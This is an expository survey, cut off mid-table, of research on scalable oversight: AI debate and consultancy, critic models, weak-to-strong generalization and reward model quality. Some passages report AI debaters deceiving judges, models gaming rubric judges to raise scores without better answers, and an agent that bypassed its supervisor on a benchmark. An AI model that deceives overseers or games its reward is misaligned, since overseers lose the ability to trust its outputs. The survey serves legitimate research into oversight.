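In consultancy, experimenters assign a single AI, the consultant, the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The judge doesn't know whether the assigned answer is right. The judge questions the consultant between its statements and then picks an answer. Consultants got 300 words per argument, so debate and consultancy transcripts had the same 900-word limit.

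Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of training on human feedback, where reviewers can't tell true answers from false ones. The consultant defends an answer picked at random, so its support is no evidence that the answer is true. Only the quality of its argument can help the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat. A harder test is whether judges do better after a debate than when they answer directly, with only the question and the two options.

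The judge also has to be at some disadvantage. Experimenters create an information gap by letting the debaters read a text that the judge can't see. The debaters can quote from the text, and a program marks the quotations that are genuine. Khan and colleagues note that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Experimenters create a capability gap by showing everyone the same question and using a weaker model as the judge.

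### Debates about a hidden text

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the debaters and consultants were all people, mostly members of New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read, so the judges began with almost no opinion. They were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In the debates, they were shown only 3.5% of the story on average. Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, often because the judge never got them to reveal the key passage.

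When GPT-4 argued instead, debate lost its advantage, with judges right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 used quotations poorly. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer.

A few months later, Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. AI judges were right 48% of the time when they answered directly, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. For human judges the figures were 60%, 78% and 88%. The researchers also made the AI speakers more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one most likely to win. This made judges more accurate after debate but less accurate after consultancy. Stronger AI judges were more accurate than weaker ones at every level of debating skill.

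Kenton and colleagues found the same general pattern on three tasks in which the article was hidden from the judge. Debate beat direct answers for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, which gained nothing. But every judge did best when it could read the article itself. Debate helped in these experiments because it gave the judge part of the withheld article, so an overseer who has the full document should show it to the judge.

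### When the judge has already seen everything

Debate matters most where there is no document to give the judge and the judge can't work out the answer. The results were much less encouraging on Kenton and colleagues' tasks of this kind, such as mathematics and logic. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than when it answered directly. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change. Gemma 7B did worse, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters.

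A debate gives the judge another cue, which the judge can end up following instead of a more reliable one. Suppose the side with the right answer makes the more convincing case in 70% of debates. Always following the more convincing side would raise the accuracy of a judge with no idea of the answer from 50% to 70%, but would lower the accuracy of a judge that is right 85% of the time without the debate to 70%.

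An ideal judge would follow the debate only when it was unsure of its own answer, which could make it slightly more accurate. A judge that can't tell which side argued better gains no accuracy from the debate and may abandon correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the AI defended the answer it would have chosen itself. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When the AI faced an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

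### Human and AI judges in 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 decisions from people in five experiments, and more than 75,000 from AI models. The questions concerned ten developments in science and technology. For one question, the judge had to decide whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or had funded research into them and then decided they weren't viable. About half the people started with the right general belief about their topic (that supersonic aircraft exist, for example) and half with the wrong one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, in three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge.

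Each person chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). Among people who questioned a consultant instead of reading a debate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise in accuracy is statistically significant, but it started below chance. If that low start was partly bad luck, accuracy would probably have risen somewhat whatever people read. The final 57.6% is not clearly better than chance, and it is only about nine points above the final figure for consultancy, a gap of little more than one standard error.

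Another experiment strengthens this result. People answered a question, read a debate about it, and answered again before discussing it in a group. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate. That rise wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests, but across both experiments about 200 people were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, which is clearly better than guessing. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time. The group discussion did not improve accuracy further.

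AI judges started out knowing much more. The table shows six of the eight models, along with the 92 people.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss was close to significant (p = 0.068). Its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and that drop was significant.

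Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The judge models' training data probably included most of the facts raised in the debates, so the debates gave them little new information. But that doesn't explain why some of them became less accurate. Gemma scored at about chance on questions it had mostly answered correctly before, as if the two opposing arguments had cancelled out its prior knowledge.

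Debate didn't reliably correct mistaken beliefs in AI judges either. When the researchers instructed these judges to hold the false general belief about a topic, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%.

### A critic that is better than the judge

In these debates, one side always had to defend a wrong answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops that requirement. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

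The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying incorrect solutions. Each of the two scores is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

so a judge that accepts everything gets no credit for the incorrect solutions.

Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 0.14 to 0.16 in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions. In one pairing, a simpler prompt for the judge improved its verdicts without a critic, and the gain from adding the critic fell from 0.140 to 0.073.

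In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at recognizing wrong solutions than the judge was without a critic, and the judge kept checking the work itself. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. When the judge was gpt-oss-20B, 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic showed independent checking, compared with 16–31% with one.

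There were only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so it is unclear which matters more. A company could test both before relying on a critic by using solutions already known to be right or wrong and examining how the judge reaches its verdicts. It could also save money by stopping after the critic's first statement, because later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

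### Gain and final accuracy

Weak judges often gain the most from debate, which can sound like a reason to prefer them. But a judge's gain only shows whether that judge should hear the arguments. The choice between judges depends on their accuracy after both have heard the same arguments, and they start from different places:

weak judge's final lead = weak judge's starting lead + (weak judge's gain − strong judge's gain)

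The starting lead is normally negative. A weaker judge finishes ahead only if its extra gain is larger than its initial deficit.

Elasky and colleagues tested this almost directly by giving the finished transcripts for the programming tasks to two judges. Qwen3.5-122B had written the solutions and arguments in those transcripts, and both judges came from the same model family.

| What the judge read | Weaker judge (Qwen3.5-35B) | Stronger judge (Qwen3.5-122B) |
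|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Solution and the proposer's defense | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and the critic's first statement | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

Reading the full debate instead of the solution alone raised the weaker judge's score by 0.172 and the stronger judge's by 0.036. This narrowed the stronger judge's lead from 0.140 to 0.004. With the simpler prompt, the weaker judge finished ahead, 0.847 to 0.839, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

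A cheaper judge may do nearly as well if the overseer has a good critic available. This is probably because both judges relied on the critic's ability. In the pairings where debate worked, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own. If a judge mostly adopts the critic's view, it will also adopt the critic's mistakes.

The gap between gain and final accuracy is much wider in Carro and colleagues' results. People gained 16.3 percentage points from debate and GPT-5.2 gained 5.5, but GPT-5.2 finished 32.8 points ahead of the people. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which lost accuracy, finished 21 points ahead of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, about half of whom began with a mistaken belief about their topic. Even so, the claim that humans benefit from debate and AI judges don't is a reason to let some of the AI judges answer without a debate, not to appoint human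 judges for these questions.

### Cooperation instead of debate

If a weak judge can't follow an argument between experts, the experts might settle it themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* on 620 expert-level exam questions on which two AI models had disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its original answer for five rounds. In the cooperative condition, the models looked for the premise or step that divided them, and after each round either model could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then judged the result.

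Averaged over two pairs of experts, two judges and three sets of questions, accuracy was:

| What the judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both experts | 57.0% |
| A cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

Judges scored 19.6% without help and 49.2% after reading a debate, but on average they apparently learned nothing from the debates about which side was right. A judge with no help had to choose from all the options on the exam, while a judge who read a debate knew which two answers were in dispute. One of those two was always right, so tossing a coin between them would have scored 50%.

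Cooperation did better, though the judge contributed little. The two experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their agreed answer 605 times out of 607, including nearly every time it was wrong. The more accurate expert in each pair gave a correct first answer 64.6% of the time, so an overseer who knew which expert that was could have done slightly better by accepting its first answer and skipping the discussion.

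This also explains why cooperation suited weak judges best. Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by how well they answered without help. With one of the two pairs of experts, cooperation raised accuracy over debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judge and lowered it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones. Judges need skill to benefit from a debate but hardly any to approve an answer the experts agree on, so switching to cooperation removes most of the difference between judges.

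On graduate-level science questions, for example, Gemma-3-4B scored 50.0% with debate and 65.9% with cooperation, a gain of 15.9 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini gained only 3.6 points, from 63.9% to 67.5%, but still scored slightly higher than Gemma with cooperation.

The ranking of the judges is not very secure, because without help Gemma scored 26.2% on those science questions and GPT-4o-mini 24.6%, a difference of about two questions. The method also depends on both experts honestly looking for the right answer. Two models that shared a mistake, or a reason to mislead the judge, could agree on a wrong answer, and no one would challenge it.

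### As the capability gap widens

Most of these experiments compare only a few judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested many models in both roles and gave each one a rating as a judge and another as a debater. They used the Elo system from chess, in which the chance that a judge beats a debater, by picking the right answer, depends on the difference between their ratings:

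chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((debater's rating − judge's rating)/400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies.

On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but not noticeably better debaters. Two other sets gave similar results, while on a fourth, more capable models were not much better at either role. If this pattern holds, a weaker judge makes debate less accurate, while more capable debaters make little difference.

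That last part may not hold for future systems. Khan and colleagues point out that developers had trained the models in these debates to be honest, which may handicap whichever one has to defend a wrong answer. Researchers did not train debaters to win in any of the experiments described here, and a model trained to win might become much better at lying.

Engels and colleagues also used their fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 points below the model it oversees in general ability. With a gap that size, people would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of eleven. The estimate for debate was 51.7%, and it falls toward 50% as the gap grows. The estimates for the other three oversight games, which included finding deliberately hidden flaws in code, were between 9.4% and 13.5%. Debate's estimate is far higher only because a judge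 can win half the time by guessing, which almost never works in the other games.

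## Students that outperform the weaker supervisors who trained them

Debate is meant to improve a weak judge's verdicts. Another approach trains a stronger model on those verdicts, mistakes included, in the hope that it will learn the task but not the mistakes. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when the trained model becomes more accurate than the supervisor that labeled its examples.

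Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. It has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples. This model is the supervisor.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could have achieved with perfect labels.

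The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 10/20, or one half. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

A more accurate student can have a lower PGR, the share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's ceiling that the student closes. In one test, AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, supervised two newer models. One reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. The other reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 42%.

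In the main experiments, the supervisors and students were models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, and the students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model roughly at GPT-2's level supervised it. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% when the supervisor was closer to them in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people would prefer. This result is the least encouraging for oversight, because developers use such predictions to train AI assistants.

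Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. This raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. None of their methods worked in every setting.

### Random errors and systematic errors

A student can be more accurate than its labels if their errors follow no pattern it can learn. Suppose a supervisor answers many kinds of yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time, and all questions of one kind have the same answer. The student learns the most common label for each kind.

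If each label has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, correct labels will usually outnumber wrong ones, and the student will become more accurate as it sees more labels. But if the supervisor is always right about 70% of the kinds of examples and always wrong about the other 30%, the student will learn the wrong answers for that 30%, however many labels it sees.

| Labels for each kind of question | Student's accuracy if errors are independent | Student's accuracy if errors are systematic |
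|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 70% |

Real supervisors make both systematic and random errors. If this supervisor always mislabeled 15% of the kinds and made its other errors at random, a student with plenty of labels would approach 85% accuracy. With a ceiling of 100%, that is a PGR of one half.

Burns and colleagues trained students on two equally accurate sets of artificial labels for science questions. In one set, the errors were random. The other set came from a supervisor that used only some of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce its errors exactly. Students became much more accurate than the labels with random errors, but hardly more accurate than the labels with reproducible errors.

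In a more extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question stating the supervisor's verdict, which made the supervisor trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the reward for confidence, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

Errors made by real language models seem to fall between these extremes. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. Some students became more accurate early in training, then less accurate as they began to fit their supervisors' errors. Stopping training when the students were most accurate would have raised the PGR on the language questions by about 15 percentage points. But finding that point requires the correct answers, which an overseer of a superhuman system wouldn't have.

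A large student model also already knows a lot from its general training, called pre-training, and the labels may mainly indicate which task it should apply that knowledge to. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that pre-training is necessary for the effect, although its tests on language models mostly concerned judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied models that learned from scarce examples or unreliable rewards. One small Llama model failed in all their settings at first, but succeeded after further training that included worked reasoning.

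Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human supervisors may get worse results than the weak models in their experiments did. The student models in those experiments were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, but such text may not exist for superhuman tasks. Future models may also be very good at predicting what people will say, which would make human errors easy to copy.

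### Methods developed by AI researchers in 2026

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a very small language model, and the student was the larger Qwen3-4B-Base. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

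According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the model's score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

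Unlike an overseer of superhuman systems, the agents could have their predictions scored against the correct answers as often as they liked. They never saw the answers, but they could keep whatever raised the score, including a lucky random seed. The high PGR on mathematics suggests that the best method didn't succeed just by exploiting this feedback.

A high PGR also doesn't mean the student learned much from its supervisor. One method with a PGR of 0.93 searched the student's internal activity, without labels, for a pattern that seemed to separate true from false. It used the supervisor's labels to decide which end of the pattern meant "true" and how much weight to give each training example. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. The researchers disqualified that entry.

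Other methods try to remove bad labels or responses before the student learns from them. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict which labels are right and trains the student only on those. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) compares a weak model before and after it was trained to follow human preferences, and favors responses that the training made more likely. Simple filtering is less reliable. Burns and colleagues found that keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when about 60% of all its labels were right, but not when 70–80% were. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that directly imitating weaker models can damage abilities a strong student already has.

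### Disagreement and improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount it disagrees with it. The result is for tasks where the answer is a number, and measures error by the average squared difference:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

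The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 25 and the misfit is 9, the student's error is at most 16.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. It treats each complete set of predictions as a point in space. The student can reach only some points, and training takes it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. If the truth is also reachable, and so is every point on a straight line between two reachable points, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth must form an angle of at least 90 degrees. Otherwise the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving toward the truth. The squared distance from supervisor to truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

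So a student can avoid copying even its supervisor's systematic errors if it cannot represent them. In the earlier example, the student could tell the kinds of question apart and represent any set of answers to them, so it copied every systematic error.

When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models' roles, so that the better model supervised the worse one, the misfit between student and supervisor roughly equaled the accuracy the student lost. A student that disagrees with its supervisor may therefore have avoided the supervisor's mistakes or made new ones. They also found that with little pre-training data, the simpler of two models could end up better at the task, so size alone doesn't determine which model is stronger.

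On three sets of real chemical data, the gain was close to the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, with an additional error term in the more realistic cases. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) notes that such results guarantee an improvement only when the misfit exceeds the additional error.

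Later theory describes which of the supervisors' errors survive in the student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies students that learn from several supervisors at once. In one pair of cases, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error. The student can do worse than its supervisors because it can't represent the truth exactly. These results apply to simple (linear) students, so they are only a rough guide to language models.

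### Models of human judges

Psychologists found a similar effect in people decades earlier. In judgmental bootstrapping, a researcher fits a formula, usually a weighted sum of cues, to one person's judgments and then uses the formula instead of the person. The formula is never fitted to the right answers, but it often predicts them better than the person does. (The comparison with weak-to-strong training is our own. Burns and colleagues use "bootstrapping" for something else, a chain in which each model trains a slightly larger one.)

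In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg fitted such formulas to the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had used personality-test scores to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reports that the average correlation with the actual diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas.

The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired psychologist may give a score less weight in the afternoon than in the morning, and a formula fitted to many judgments averages this out. But if the psychologist always gives one score too much weight, the formula will too.

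The formula is much simpler than the psychologist, so a student can outperform its supervisor without being more capable. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explores a related possibility in which the teacher and the student are the same kind of model, and the student sees too few of the teacher's labels to reproduce the teacher exactly.

Dawes also reports that formulas with random weights had an average correlation of 0.30, as long as each cue counted in the right direction, and that equal weights raised this to 0.34. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from combining the cues consistently rather than from the psychologists' own weights. Weak-to-strong experiments need a similar control, a strong model that never sees the supervisor's labels. Wen and colleagues included one by simply asking the student for its answers.

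### Can a weaker teacher produce a better student?

So far we have compared a student with its own supervisor. A stronger claim is that a student learns more from a weak teacher than from a strong one.

Most of the direct evidence is against the idea that weaker supervisors train better students. In Burns and colleagues' experiments on language and chess, larger supervisors led to a higher performance gap recovered (PGR). They were also usually more accurate, so their students generally ended up more accurate too. In one of Charikar and colleagues' chemical tasks, the largest of eight teachers produced the best student, with an error of 1.07, and the smallest produced the worst, with 1.24. Among the other six, student error did not fall steadily as teacher size increased, but the differences were small.

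In *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) showed that a student can still, in theory, learn more from a limited teacher than from the correct answers. Their student predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, has fewer training examples than features, and fits those examples exactly.

With 500 features and 200 examples, for instance, the student can't work out all 500 weights. The correct answers include small contributions from hundreds of weak features, and the student partly mistakes these for effects of other features. If a teacher knows the true weights of the strong features and ignores the weak ones, its labels are less accurate but easier to learn from.

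In one of the paper's examples, where the labels have no random noise, the formulas imply that the best such teacher uses about 200 of the 500 features. The table gives squared error as a percentage of the total variation in the correct answers.

| Source of the labels | Error in the labels | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0% | 4.7% |
| Teacher that ignores the weak features | 2.0% | 3.6% |

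The less accurate labels reduce the student's error by about a quarter. But the teacher's error is lower than either student's, so the teacher is the best of the three to ask for a verdict.

This result requires a teacher that ignores the right features. The student must also have fewer examples than features, because otherwise training on a teacher's answers can't beat training on the correct ones in this model. Even the best teacher doesn't change how quickly the student's error falls as the number of examples grows.

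Ildiz and colleagues trained an image classifier on labels from each of three smaller classifiers. The student outperformed its teacher every time, but never outperformed the same classifier trained on correct labels. They attribute this shortfall to the smaller classifiers not ignoring the features they should have ignored.

### When a more accurate reward model teaches more slowly

A reward model judges a language model's answers by scoring them, and developers use the scores to train the language model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) found that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model less effectively than one that often ranks answers wrongly.

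Accuracy here depends only on how the reward model ranks pairs of answers, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a language model is equally likely to give a good or a bad answer to each question. One reward model always scores the good answer 0.51 and the bad one 0.49. Another scores one answer 0.9 and the other 0.1, but gives the good answer the higher score on only 66% of questions.

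The language model's initial rate of improvement is proportional to the average difference in score between good and bad answers, which is 0.02 for the accurate reward model and 0.8 × (0.66 − 0.34) = 0.256 for the less accurate one. The language model therefore improves about 13 times as fast at first with the less accurate reward model. But if it learns each question separately, the less accurate reward model can get it to only 66% good answers, while the accurate one will eventually get it close to 100%.

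Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores by the reward variance over the answers the language model is likely to write. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer.

The researchers tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a separate, high-quality reward model to supply the "true" scores in place of human preferences. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the differences between the true scores without changing their order. They put all the reward models on the same overall scale so that the differences in variance would not just reflect different units. The table shows four of the seven reward sources they compared.

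| Source of reward | Accuracy on Pythia's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on Pythia's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Reward model trained only on other models' answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| True scores | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

Pythia improved more slowly when trained with the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the training questions, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true scores. With longer training, the benefit of imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse, because Pythia learned to earn high scores without giving better answers.

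The accurate but slow reward model was artificial, and the experiment didn't compare weak reward models with strong ones. Razin and colleagues also tested four publicly available reward models and found that the best one depended on which language model they were training. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance in its scores. Training with it raised its own scores the most but didn't produce the best answers.

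A company that uses a reward model only to choose the best of several finished answers has no reason to prefer a less accurate reward model. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate one is always optimal for that purpose, no matter how close together its scores are.

### The supervisor's own accuracy

Training a student that reaches 80% accuracy doesn't make a supervisor with 70% accuracy any more accurate. The student's success therefore isn't evidence that weaker supervisors judge better. The student is normally the stronger model, so its success fits the ordinary expectation that stronger models are better judges. Most weak-to-strong experiments don't support the claim that weaker overseers judge better either, because they start with a supervisor that is less accurate than a strong model trained on correct labels. They need this gap in accuracy to measure how much of it the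 student recovers.

A company with thousands of verdicts from a weak reviewer might get a better judge by training a strong model on them, but those verdicts can't be used to check whether the new judge is better. Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions are exactly the same under two different sets of correct answers. The misfit between labels and predictions is therefore 1 in both cases. Yet the student's squared error is higher than the supervisor's under one set (4.25 versus 3.25) and lower under the other (8.25 versus 11.25). The company could distinguish these cases only by checking some of the answers independently.

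## Deciding what an evaluator should see

An overseer can measure how reliable each cue is on a set of checked outputs and then decide which cues the judge should see. The measurement stays useful only if later outputs resemble the checked ones. The German cities met this condition because nobody was making small cities famous to mislead the people judging them. Later AI outputs may not resemble the checked ones, because developers often train a model on a judge's verdicts, which favors whatever raises the judge's score.

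### When the verdicts are used for training

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* models the score this way:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Training can raise the score by improving the answers or by adding features the judge wrongly rewards. In the earlier example, there were 100 pairs in which only one answer cited a source, and that answer was correct in 80 of them. Suppose training leads the model to add sources to wrong answers, so that in another 60 pairs only the wrong answer cites one. The validity of the cue falls from 0.80 to 80/160, or 0.50. The judge hasn't changed, but a citation no longer helps it pick the correct answer.

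In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of decline. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and science questions. An AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models.

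With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving. The stronger judge was therefore the better choice here, though it also made mistakes.

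A check before training would have made GPT-4o-mini look acceptable. It agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria when judging the untrained model's medical answers. That figure covers all criteria, so it isn't directly comparable with the error rate on new credits. GPT-4o-mini made more mistakes as training went on, but the kinds of mistakes hardly changed. About a third of all wrong credits in the study went to answers that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

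The list of criteria caused another problem. Even when the stronger judge was used in training, strong models that had the list preferred the trained model's answers, while strong models without it preferred the original model's. The trained answers covered more points but were worse on factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. The list left out some of what makes an answer good.

People's approval can have the same effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that systems trained on approval may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then check less carefully, and their approval would become an even poorer guide to quality.

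### Why an overseer might commit to seeing or using less

Good's theorem assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't change what the judge is trying to find out. Economists have modeled cases where it does, in which a principal relies on an agent. The principals in these models reason perfectly, and they gain from having or using less information only because the agent then behaves differently.

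Crémer showed in *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) that making it easier to get information about an agent's performance can make the principal's threats less credible. Suppose an employer warns that she will dismiss anyone whose project fails. If she can easily find out why a project failed, she may learn that a good worker had bad luck and prefer to keep him. Workers who expect this have less reason to work hard. The employer might do better if investigating failures were too difficult, because workers would then believe her threat.

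Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes seeing what an agent did from seeing how it turned out. In Prat's main example, recast here with a fund manager, the agent bets on whether a share will rise or fall, and both are equally likely. Half the managers are good. A good manager always recognizes a coming rise but has no insight into falls, and a bad manager has no insight into either. The manager doesn't know which kind he is and wants the client to think he is good.

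The table shows the probability the client would assign to the manager being good if she saw both the bet and the result and expected him to bet honestly.

| Bet | If the bet is right | If the bet is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Fall | 1/2 | 0 |

If the share rises, the manager's reputation will be 2/3 if he bet on a rise and 0 if he bet on a fall. If the share falls, his reputation will be 1/2 whichever way he bet. Betting on a rise is therefore better for his reputation, even when his own information points to a fall. A manager who always bets on a rise is right half the time, and the client learns nothing about his ability.

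Suppose the client sees only whether the bet paid off. After a success she will think there is a 3/5 chance that the manager is good, and after a failure a 2/5 chance. His best strategy is then to try to be right, so he follows his information and succeeds 5/8 of the time. The client gets better bets and learns something about the manager.

This result depends on good managers being much better at recognizing rises than falls. If they also recognized at least 75% of falls, managers would still bet honestly even when the client saw their bets, and seeing them would help her. Prat also notes that the client will always want to look once the manager has placed his bet, so she needs a way to commit in advance to not looking.

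An overseer who scores a coding agent on how expert its method looks may create a similar pressure toward conventional methods. Scoring the agent on whether the program works avoids that pressure if the tests are good. But Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that seeing results can also leave the principal worse off when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other.

An overseer can also see everything but commit to giving some of it less weight. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a designer who estimates each agent's quality from a score that agents can inflate. Agents differ in how good they are at gaming the score, and they all do more of it when the score matters more. In the simplest case, where quality and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally, the designer's expected squared error is

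(1 − β)² + β⁴

where β is the weight on the score. The first term is the cost of giving real differences in quality too little weight. The second is the cost of gaming, which grows quickly because a higher weight both encourages gaming and lets more of it into the estimate. The errors in this table follow from the formula.

| How the designer sets the weight | Weight | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
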